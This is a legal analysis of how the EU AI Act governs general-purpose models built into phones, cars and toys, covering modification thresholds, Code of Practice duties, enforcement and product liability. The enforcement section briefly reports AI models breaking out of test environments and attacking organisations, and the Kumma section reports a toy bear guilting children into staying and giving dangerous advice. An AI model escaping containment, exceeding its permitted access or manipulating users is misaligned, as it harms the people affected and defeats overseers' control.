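Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute limit but add a second test. A company would scan for the likely consequences of its modification, ranking possible failures by how severe, frequent and easy to notice they would be, as engineers do for machinery. If the scan revealed major risks, the company would become the provider regardless of compute. The test would also cover changes that involve no training. For example, letting a model search a nuclear regulator's files might be harmful, although letting it search an ordinary company archive normally would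 not be.

This deals with the hate-forum case, but every company that fine-tunes a model would have to judge its own modification, and one that had done something dangerous would have a strong incentive to find no major risk. "Major" is also much harder to apply than "a third". A company whose modification did count as major would face duties designed for the largest AI developers, possibly because of a few thousand training examples.

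The Commission justifies the high limit mainly on grounds of proportionality. It doesn't think every modification should make a company a provider, and it draws a comparison with ordinary product law, where only important changes turn an existing product into a new one. It also considers that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how modifications above the limit will change the systemic risk, so the modifier must assess it. This implies that the original provider can foresee smaller modifications and should allow for them in its own assessment.

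That is only partly convincing. The provider of a downloadable model can foresee that somebody will try to remove its safeguards, and can test how easily this works before releasing the weights, but it can't foresee what each of thousands of companies will train the model to do. Williams and colleagues make the same point, and add that modifiers may lack the information about the underlying model they need to find the risks themselves.

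A more direct approach would be to measure how much the model has changed. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose testing the original and modified versions in four broad areas of ability and adding up the differences. If the scores went from 3, 4, 2 and 5 to 3.5, 4, 2 and 4, the distance would be 0.5 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.5. The model would count as new if the distance exceeded a threshold set in law, which they left policymakers to choose.

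Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered compute as a simpler proxy for changes in behaviour, but found that the link between the two still needs experimental proof. Fine-tuning methods differ in how much they change a model for the same compute, and removing an ability is much easier than adding one. The researchers proposed experiments that would vary the amount of modification and measure the effect. The Commission cited no such experiments when it chose the one-third threshold, so the figure is best understood as a judgement about how many companies to include.

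Measuring capabilities would not reliably detect weakened safeguards, however. A model that stops refusing dangerous requests may have the same capabilities and score a distance of zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies can change while its capabilities stay the same, and they suggest measuring tendencies too, but leave this for later work.

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examines fine-tuning recipes, the data and settings a company uses each time it retrains a model. For recipes like the ones it covers, a full audit takes minutes to hours of compute. It also finds that testing one fine-tuned version doesn't show how the next will behave, so a toy company that retrains the model in its toy bear every month can't rely on January's test in June. Such an audit is far narrower than a systemic-risk assessment, but it could show whether a model still refuses what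 it refused before.

Williams and colleagues compare three policies: regulating modifiers directly, requiring original developers to limit what modifiers can do, and relying on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. Direct rules would cover a huge and varied group of companies, many of them small. Rules for original developers are easier to enforce, but they can fail once the weights are public and might lead cautious developers to forbid useful changes. Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and rules for original developers, and adding targeted duties for modifiers that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

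The Commission's approach is close to this, except that it has no intermediate duty. A company that modifies a model has either none of a model provider's duties or, if the original model has systemic risk, all of them. The one-third limit is reasonable for the full set of duties, since few companies below it could carry them out. Requiring companies below the limit to run a short test for lost safeguards and report the results would address the main criticism with little extra work, but the Commission would need a firmer legal basis than its guidelines to require this.

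For now, suppliers can fill part of the gap by contract. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests licence terms that restrict the kinds of fine-tuning a customer may do and require the customer to cover any fines the supplier incurs because of the customer's breach. Orrick warns that such terms could disqualify an open-source model from its exemptions, which depend on users being free to modify it. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for those exemptions, so their suppliers don't risk losing them by forbidding customers to remove safeguards.

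## What must the model's provider do, and how is it enforced?

The provider of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. When other companies build the model into their products, the provider must take into account the products it knows about or can reasonably foresee, but it doesn't have to approve each one. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, test their models, order changes and impose fines. It can also have a model taken off the market, but it has no easy way to remove copies from devices people already own.

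### From four duties to a procedure

Article 55 lists the four duties and leaves the detail to technical standards or, until those exist, to codes of practice. The current code is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts prepared and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) breaks the four duties into ten commitments. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof.

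A signatory must write two main documents. The first, the Safety and Security Framework, describes the company's general method: when it will test its models, how much risk it accepts, which safeguards it will add as risk rises, and who is responsible. The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model or at least two weeks before releasing that model, whichever is earlier. It must review the framework at least once a year.

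The second document, the Model Report, covers what a particular model can do, how the provider expects people to use it, the test results, the safeguards and their limits, and why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself. The provider must send the Office the report by the time it releases the model, or up to 15 business days later if it acts in good faith and sends an interim version first.

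Providers generally have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months. This schedule no longer applies to a GPT-4-class model once its provider has surpassed it. But the provider must still update the report if something seriously undermines its reasons for calling the risk acceptable, such as a serious incident or a major change in how products use the model.

### Testing and monitoring at scale

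The first duty, evaluation, includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Signatories carry out a full assessment before release and lighter checks at set points afterwards. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Testers get the version with the fewest safeguards, because the results should show what the model could do if somebody removed them. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it qualifies for lighter treatment or the provider can't find anyone suitable.

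The provider's tests have to match the model's expected use. If a phone maker plans to let its assistant read messages and make payments, the provider should test the model with similar tools. This applies to products the provider has planned or considered, and to products it knows use similar models if it can't rule out the same use for its own model.

Testing before release can't catch every failure in a product with millions of users. Suppose a model answers five requests a day on each of 40 million phones, for a total of 200 million answers a day. A dangerous failure that occurs once in every 10 million answers would happen about 20 times a day, but a test with 10,000 prompts would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

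Signatories to the Code must monitor their models after release. Samwald and colleagues suggest collecting users' feedback, paying people who find faults, watching public forums, and analysing requests and answers in ways that protect privacy. A provider that builds its model into its own product must monitor it there. The Code has no equally direct requirement for other companies' products, and how much the provider can observe in them varies. If a phone sends requests to the provider's servers, the provider may be able to see patterns of misuse. If the model runs offline in a car, the provider learns only what the carmaker and drivers report.

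### Which risks count

The second duty is to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. A signatory must always consider four:

- **Weapons:** the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyberattacks:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example on power or water supplies.
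- **Harmful manipulation:** the model makes it possible to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

Manipulation is the risk most obviously connected with consumer products. A talking bear or a phone assistant may converse with the same person for months, and Samwald and colleagues are particularly concerned about long exchanges in which people don't notice the influence. A model that could shift the opinions of millions of phone owners might be a systemic risk, whereas other laws deal with a single bear that pesters a child to buy accessories. Providers should consider, among other factors, how many people use products containing the model.

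For each of the four named risks, the provider defines measurable levels, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. It might set one level at giving a trained biologist useful advice and the next at guiding a beginner through the whole process. It then decides which levels it can accept with which safeguards, leaving a safety margin. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must not release the model until it has reduced the risk. If the model is already on the market, the provider may have to restrict or withdraw it.

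Providers judge themselves by standards they set, which is the weak point of these rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that so much discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents. The discretion is limited, because providers must justify their choices to the AI Office, which can challenge them. A fixed limit in the Act would also have become outdated quickly, as the compute threshold has. But the Office can challenge providers effectively only if it has enough specialists to find the flaws in a long technical report.

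### When something goes wrong

The third duty is to report serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI *system*, so a failure in another company's product can clearly qualify. Article 55 requires providers to report "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines for the first report:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
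| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day the provider learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. Suppose a car's assistant gives a driver dangerous instructions and the driver dies. The carmaker traces the accident to the assistant on 5 March but doesn't tell the model's provider until 20 March. The provider's report is then due on 30 March, 25 days after the carmaker found the cause.

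To reduce such delays, signatories must tell product companies and users how to report incidents, and must check sources such as news stories, social media and police reports. A supplier would also be wise to require prompt notice in its contracts. After its first report, the supplier must send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### Keeping the weights safe

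The fourth duty is cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The main concern is that somebody might steal the weights and use them without safeguards.

Many GPT-4-class models are exempt from the Code's security measures. Signatories don't have to apply them to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, because a thief would gain little. Downloadable models have long outperformed the GPT-4 of 2023, so a model that performs at that level would be exempt. A model trained in 2026 with the same compute but better methods might not be exempt. Article 55 contains no such exception, so a provider that hasn't signed the Code would have to persuade the Commission that lighter protection is adequate.

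Where the measures apply, they are much easier to follow in a data centre than in a product. The provider must at least plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, who could buy a car and take its computer apart. The provider is also supposed to keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt the weights, and let only authorised staff near the devices. It could perhaps register two million cars, but it can't stop their owners from getting to the computers inside.

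The Code allows other measures that give the same protection, such as a security chip that makes the weights very hard to extract. The duty lasts until the weights are securely deleted or publicly available for download, so for a model built into a car it could last fifteen years. This is a good reason to keep a leading model on servers and put only a smaller one in the product.

### Models no riskier than an earlier one

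A provider doesn't have to repeat all this work for every small model it makes. Under the Code, it can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk, but only if three conditions hold. The provider foresees no materially different way the harm could happen, the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible differences), and the provider knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

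For example, a provider might make a smaller version of an older model for use in cars. If the new version meets these conditions for every risk the provider has identified, it can skip the independent evaluation, the six-monthly updates and the public summary of the Model Report. The provider must still write the report and explain in it why the comparison is valid.

The reference model can be one that hasn't gone through a full assessment, if it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 and there is no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. That seems reasonable for models that millions of people had already used, but it lets a provider compare a new model with one that nobody tested to the Code's standard.

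The product can also affect the comparison, because two versions with the same weights may differ in the tools they can use or the machinery they can operate. A version that only tells stories in a toy bear might be similarly safe, while one that can unlock a car or control its heating needs closer examination.

This route is harder for a product company that becomes a model provider. The company can compare its model with the supplier's only if it has all the information needed to fully assess the supplier's model, including the weights.

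### How far into the product must the provider look?

The safety chapter covers models, not AI systems, so the model's provider doesn't have to certify the bear or check every answer it gives. But Samwald and colleagues recognise that the surrounding software and available computing power can change what a model does, and they expect providers to account for both as far as they are reasonably foreseeable.

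The provider must explain in the Model Report what it has assumed about the products that will use the model, and where it is unsure. It must also keep a detailed description of how those products integrate the model, "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". If the uses change materially, it must revisit its conclusions. For example, a provider that assessed its model for answering questions would have to revisit its conclusions if it learned that a phone maker now lets the model operate locks and alarms in millions of homes.

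The words "insofar as" leave a gap, because a supplier that asks its customers few questions has less to describe. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents widen the information gaps between model providers, system providers and the companies that use the systems. The Code encourages agreements to share information but doesn't oblige a product company to sign one. The supplier must still assess uses it could reasonably have foreseen, such as a phone assistant with access to messages and contacts.

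### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta, Apple and the Chinese developers Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax were not on the list, which the Commission says may lag behind new signatures.

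A company that hasn't signed the Code of Practice has the same duties under the Act. The European Commission expects it to report how it intends to comply, and says in its guidelines that the company may face more requests for information because the AI Office knows less about its methods. If Apple is the provider of a model with systemic risk, as it may be for Cloud Pro, it will have to show the Office how it complies without relying on the Code.

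### What the product company receives

The provider sends the Model Report to the AI Office, not to the companies that build on the model. Under Article 53(1)(b), the provider must give those companies enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own duties under the Act. This requirement covers all general-purpose models except certain open-source models without systemic risk.

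Annex XII requires the provider to document at least the model's intended tasks, the types of systems it suits, the acceptable use policy, the release date, the licence, the architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the tools needed for integration. Where applicable, the provider must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it selected them.

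A product company can ask the model's provider for more information if it needs it. Under the Code's transparency chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), signatories must normally reply within 14 days. They may protect trade secrets, other confidential business information and intellectual property, and the recipient must keep what it receives confidential.

Annex XII doesn't mention training compute or whether the model has systemic risk. The provider has to document the compute under Annex XI, but that documentation is for the authorities. A company that only builds the model into a product will struggle to argue that it needs the compute figure, because its duties don't depend on that figure.

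A company that plans to retrain the model has a better argument, because it needs both facts to apply the one-third test and know which duties it would have. The supplier could still claim that the exact compute is a trade secret. That claim is much weaker for the classification, which the Commission is meant to publish under the Act anyway. The supplier could confirm that a planned modification stays below one third of the original compute without revealing the total.

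A published summary of a Model Report is strong evidence that the model is in the systemic-risk tier, because the safety chapter applies only to models in that tier. Signatories publish these summaries where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The absence of a summary proves little, because similarly safe models don't need one.

Article 89(2) gives the product company a right to complain to the Commission about any breach of the Act by its supplier, such as withholding required documentation or failing to act on reports of a dangerous fault. The complaint must name the supplier's point of contact, describe the facts, identify the provisions concerned and explain why the company thinks the supplier broke them. Article 89 sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't oblige the Commission to open a case. A small toy company may also hesitate to accuse the only supplier of a model its product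 depends on. A contractual right to the information will therefore usually be more useful.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission usually starts by asking for information. It can demand the documents a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and anything else it needs to check compliance (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). The AI Office may hold talks with the provider before the Commission sends a request. Stan notes that a provider can be fined just for refusing a request, even if its model turns out to be safe.

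According to its *Article 92* page, the European Commission can also test the model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. For this, it can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A separate regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, it covers how providers must grant access, how the Commission selects experts, and the provider's rights to see the file and respond to preliminary findings.

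The Commission's strongest powers are in Article 93, which lets it "request" that a provider comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54, take steps to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These requests are effectively orders, since the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them. It can request steps against a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding a serious and substantiated concern. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

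The provision that lets the Commission order compliance does not cover Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. It therefore gives the Commission no express power to order a provider without an incident-reporting system to set one up. The Commission could still fine the provider for the breach, which would probably have the same effect.

Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* lists the other grounds for a fine: withholding information or supplying misleading information, ignoring a measure under Article 93, and denying access to a model. In each case the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently.

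The turnover rule matters a lot to a product company that becomes a model provider, because the 3% applies to its total turnover, not just its AI income. For a carmaker with a turnover of €150 billion, the maximum fine would be €4.5 billion. For a toy company with a turnover of €100 million, it would be €15 million, or 15% of a year's sales. The Court of Justice can cancel a fine, reduce it or, as Mishcon de Reya shows, increase it.

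### What happens to devices already sold?

Suppose the Commission finds that a GPT-4-class model poses an unacceptable risk and tells its provider to withdraw it from the EU. The effect on products would depend mostly on where the model runs:

| Where the model runs | What the provider can do | Effect on devices already sold |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's servers | Stop answering requests from the EU | The feature stops at once, unless the product company switches to another model |
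| The product company's servers | End the licence and demand deletion | The feature stops when the product company complies |
| The device, with software updates | Ask the product company to remove or replace the model | The feature changes on devices that install the update |
| The device, without updates | Stop supplying copies for new devices | Existing devices carry on as before |

In the first case, the provider is still supplying the model every time the bear answers a child, so a restriction on making the model available also covers toys sold years earlier, which might then stop answering.

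Enforcement is harder when the model runs on the device itself, because restricting the model's supply stops new sales but doesn't affect copies on phones already sold. A recall could go further, but the Act defines recall only for AI systems, where it includes disabling them as well as returning them. If the same meaning applies to models, the provider would have to try to have those copies disabled.

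The provider often can't do that alone, because only the phone maker can update its phones. Article 93 is addressed to model providers, so the Commission can't use it to order the phone maker to send the update. The Commission would have to rely on the provider's contract with the phone maker or on the authorities that supervise the product. An update also wouldn't replace every copy. If 85% of two million cars installed one, 300,000 would still run the old model.

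A provider that did everything it could would have a good defence against a fine. A provider that supplied its weights to a phone maker without keeping the right to demand an update might not, because the Commission could call that negligent. If the weights are downloadable, the provider can take down its own copy, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

For these reasons, and because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, the Commission would probably try something milder first, such as a new filter or a ban on certain uses. A filter on the provider's servers can protect every device within hours. A product company should still plan for the worst case by testing a replacement model in advance and negotiating a notice period, although an urgent order could leave the supplier unable to give that notice.

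### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is about one person for each of the more than 30 providers that received the Office's first requests in August. The work includes reading Model Reports, testing models and checking compute figures that only the provider can calculate. An open letter from civil society groups, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

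The August requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They came a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, in which its models broke out of a test environment. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

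In October the Office sent both companies specific questions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews article, reports that the Office had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, and asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices.

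Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month, though the decision could slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research. Lawyers quoted in the press doubt that the model rules cover incidents during testing. The Commission can cite Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. That argument is strong for a model already on the market, whose provider must manage its risks throughout its lifecycle, but weaker for one the developer has never released, such as the internal research model involved in the Hugging Face attack.

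Both cases concern developers' own tests, so they are unlikely to settle how much a supplier must know about a phone or toy that uses its model, or what a recall would require. But if the Commission decides that the two developers assessed their risks poorly, suppliers will probably ask product companies more questions about how they use the models and insist on faster reports when something goes wrong.

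## What duties does the product company have of its own?

A company that builds another company's model into its product still has duties for its own AI system and for the finished product. It must tell people that they are dealing with an AI, mark the content the system generates and avoid banned practices. If the AI protects people's safety, heavier duties may begin in 2028, and if the product injures somebody, the company may have to pay compensation. These duties don't depend on training compute, so they are the same for a model trained with 10^23 FLOP as for one trained with 10^25.

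### Telling people and marking content

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the article include voice assistants, AI companions and robotic pets, but exclude features that hold no conversation, such as spam filters, autocomplete and transcription. The duty falls on the product company because that company is the system's provider. The Commission only encourages model suppliers to help, though such help can count towards a supplier's own duty to reduce systemic risks.

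One prominent notice before the first conversation, telling users that they are dealing with an AI, is usually enough. A product that talks should give the notice in words, not just with a tone. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague word like "assistant". The system must also identify itself as an AI whenever somebody asks what it is. The Commission thinks repeated reminders are likely to be necessary for children and for companion products that people may become attached to. A phone assistant that calls a restaurant to book a table must tell whoever answers that it is an AI and who it is calling for.

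The company can skip the notice if a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* page calls for reading this exception narrowly, since it leaves people without the information.

Article 50 also requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect their origin. For a talking toy, this could mean an inaudible signal in the artificial voice. The marking duty doesn't cover source code, very short outputs or help with standard editing. The 2026 amendments gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to add the marking, but no extra time to tell people about the AI. Both duties now apply to older and newer systems.

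National authorities enforce most of these duties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For large companies, the limit is the higher of the two. The European Parliament and Council extended the use of the lower limit to "small mid-cap" companies, which have outgrown the definition of a small business but have fewer than 750 staff. A toy company of that size with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks a fine of at most €3 million for breaking Article 50.

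The company must also take measures to help its staff understand AI. Since July 2026, the Act has stated that no individual is required to have a particular level of knowledge.

### When a product counts as high-risk

The Act's heavier duties for AI systems include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. The law firm Osborne Clarke's guide *Artificial intelligence* sets out two conditions that bring a consumer product under these duties through Article 6(1). First, the AI must be a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one. Second, those laws must require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

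The 2026 amendments narrowed the first condition. A component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only assists users, adds convenience or improves performance is not a safety component, and according to a recital, being inside a regulated product doesn't make it one. Most chat features therefore fall outside the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026), published for comment in May, take a similar approach. According to datalawgy's summary, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, they treat lane assistance in a car as a safety component, but not AI that recommends music in a connected toy.

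Article 6(1b) still covers a system if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, whatever its maker intended. A music player that stops working endangers nobody, but it is harder to decide what counts as a malfunction in a system that gives advice.

Even for high-risk AI, the duties can come from different laws. Annex I has two parts. For products in Section A, such as toys, gas appliances, radio equipment and medical devices, the AI Act's requirements apply directly. For those in Section B, which includes cars, they have to come through the product's own safety law. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that machinery has moved to Section B and that the Commission must write the relevant requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Assuming that the product needs outside assessment, some typical features compare as follows:

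| Feature | Safety component? | Source of any high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that answers questions and plays music | No | None |
| AI that shuts off a gas boiler when it detects a leak | Yes | The AI Act |
| AI that keeps a car in its lane | Yes | EU vehicle law |
| AI that stops a robot mower near a child | Yes | EU machinery law |

It isn't entirely clear when a product meets the condition about outside assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer check its own product if it follows official standards, and require an outside body only if it doesn't. Being able to self-assess doesn't seem to take a product out of the high-risk category by itself, because amended Article 43(3) lets makers of products with high-risk AI keep that option, provided that they also apply standards covering the AI requirements. A manufacturer could argue otherwise, on the grounds that the law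 doesn't "require" outside assessment if it follows the standards. Outside assessment now doesn't count if a product needs it only because of its radio signals. Otherwise a phone or a connected toy might have met the condition merely because it has Wi-Fi.

The high-risk rules for these products apply from 2 August 2028. They cover a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Commission must decide by August 2027 where existing product law gives enough protection to replace some of the Act's requirements.

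### The Kumma bear

In November 2025, the American consumer group PIRG reported on tests of four chatbot toys for children aged 3 to 12. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, which quotes the report, some of the toys talked in depth about sexually explicit topics, advised on where a child could find matches or knives, or acted dismayed when the user wanted to leave.

One of the four was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singaporean company FoloToy. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that Kumma explained how to find and light matches, and discussed sex at length when researchers prompted it. The tests did not measure how often children heard such responses. OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its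 usage policies, and FoloToy said it would withdraw the bear for a safety audit.

OpenAI has until August 2027 to meet the model rules for GPT-4o. But if FoloToy sold the same bear in the EU in December 2026, its duties as the system's provider would apply immediately, even though the company is based in Singapore.

#### What the bear has to tell the child

FoloToy would have to make the bear explain that it is an AI, in words a young child understands. "I'm a computer, not a real bear" would be better than "I use a large language model", because the Commission doesn't accept a purely technical description. The bear would need to repeat this from time to time and answer truthfully if a child asked whether it was alive. FoloToy would be unwise to rely on the exception for obvious cases, because a four-year-old might not realise that a talking bear contains a machine, even if a parent might.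 The company would also have to mark the bear's artificial voice. It could buy a voice generator that does this, but it would remain responsible for the result.

#### Whether the bear is high-risk

The bear is probably not high-risk, because its chat function is for entertainment and has no safety purpose. But an authority could call advice on lighting matches a malfunction that endangers health, which would make the chat function a safety component under Article 6(1b). It could also argue that a bear whose whole purpose is conversation is an AI system that is itself a toy, and so doesn't need a safety function to be high-risk.

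Either argument would succeed only if the condition about outside assessment were also met. Under the Toy Safety Directive of 2009, a manufacturer can assess its own toy if official standards cover all the relevant hazards. Otherwise, an independent body must examine it. The established standards cover hazards such as small parts, flammability and noise, but not conversation. If the authority regarded dangerous advice as a hazard under toy law, FoloToy would struggle to show that it could assess the bear without an independent body. The amendments were meant to narrow the high-risk category, so these arguments may well fail, but a company designing a toy for sale in 2028 should take them into account.

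The answer would change if the bear inferred a child's mood from the sound of her voice. It would then contain an emotion recognition system, which Annex III lists among the high-risk uses of AI. The rules for Annex III uses start earlier, on 2 December 2027. Guessing her mood from her words alone would not count as emotion recognition, because the Act's definition requires biometric data.

#### Toy safety law

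FoloToy had to make the bear safe without waiting for the high-risk rules. The 2009 directive already requires a manufacturer to analyse a toy's hazards, keep technical documentation and apply the CE mark before selling it. It also sets a general requirement that toys must not endanger users' safety or health, bearing in mind how children behave. An authority could reasonably apply that requirement to a bear that explains how to light a match. Applying it to sexual conversation is harder, because the directive's detailed requirements concern physical hazards.

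From 1 August 2030, the new Toy Safety Regulation will replace the current directive and require manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health from digital toys. Until then, much depends on how broadly national authorities read "health" in the current directive.

#### Exploiting a child's age

Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age. According to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban applies only if the system materially distorts a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A system that has this effect is banned even if the company didn't intend it.

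The advice about matches could easily lead to significant harm, but a bear that answers a child as it would answer an adult arguably ignores her age without exploiting it. Acting hurt when she wants to stop playing comes closer to exploitation, because it uses a small child's attachment to keep her there. However, one prolonged evening of play would hardly be significant harm. The ban would fit best if the bear both exploited a child's age and put her at risk of significant harm, for example by using her wish to please it to push her into dangerous dares. The Commission's guidelines on banned practices give a similar example of a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges.

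FoloToy therefore has a fair defence on the published facts, though it would take a large risk if it left the behaviour in place after the tests. Fines for banned practices go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A phone maker can break this ban without intending such images if its image generator foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards. It can't assume that the model's supplier has dealt with this, because the ban applies to whoever puts the system on the market.

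### Changing what the AI is for

Suppose a company sells a general chat assistant that is not high-risk. A smartwatch maker installs it and advertises that the watch can tell from wearers' symptoms whether they need urgent treatment. That purpose would probably make the software a medical device that needs outside assessment, and therefore a high-risk AI system. Under Article 25, the watch company would then become the provider of that system because it changed the intended purpose. It would not become the provider of the underlying model.

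The assistant's original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it has to cooperate. Since the 2026 amendments, this expressly includes, where relevant, providing sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

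Article 25 also covers a company that buys a safety component for a Section A product. If a boiler maker buys leak-detection AI from a specialist and sells it in its boilers under its own name, the boiler maker counts as the provider and must meet the high-risk duties.

In either example, the provider of the high-risk system needs a written agreement with the model's supplier that specifies the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This goes further than the standard documentation model providers owe every product company, and it gives a small company some leverage over a large supplier. Suppliers that fail to cooperate or to make the agreement can now face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, with the same lower cap for smaller companies.

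The rule on written agreements has no opt-out like the one for the original provider of a system. A model supplier can forbid high-risk uses in its licence, but a watch company that ignored the licence would still need the agreement and would probably not get it. Article 25 exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from the agreement, but not those that supply general-purpose models. Read literally, the rule requires a developer that publishes a downloadable model for anyone to use to make an agreement with every company that builds it into a high-risk product, including companies it has never heard of. These duties start with the high-risk rules, so for the watch and the boiler they begin in August 2028.

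### Who supervises the product's AI

Under amended Article 75, the AI Office alone oversees AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines, and AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model.

There are several exceptions, and the most relevant here is for products covered by Annex I, which include toys, cars and radio equipment such as phones. If a toy company trained its own general-purpose model for a toy bear, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the system in the bear. If the company also used the model for a chatbot on its website, the Office would supervise the chatbot too.

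It is less clear which authority supervises a chat assistant on a phone. The exception covers any AI system "related to" an Annex I product, not only high-risk systems, although Article 2(2), which the same regulation amended, does have that limit. A phone maker that wanted a single supervisor could argue that its assistant isn't "related to" the phone because it has nothing to do with the phone's safety. The wording favours the national authority for an assistant built into the phone, but the AI Office has the better claim to supervise an app that people download.

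Where the Office is in charge, it can inspect premises, order access to the system and impose fines. It can also add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months to announce whether it will.

### Paying for harm

An injured child's right to compensation comes from national laws implementing the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, rather than from the AI Act. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under EU product law, each individual item has its own date of being placed on the market. If a toy company delivers one bear to a European shop on 8 December and an identical one on 10 December, the old rules cover the first and the new rules cover the second.

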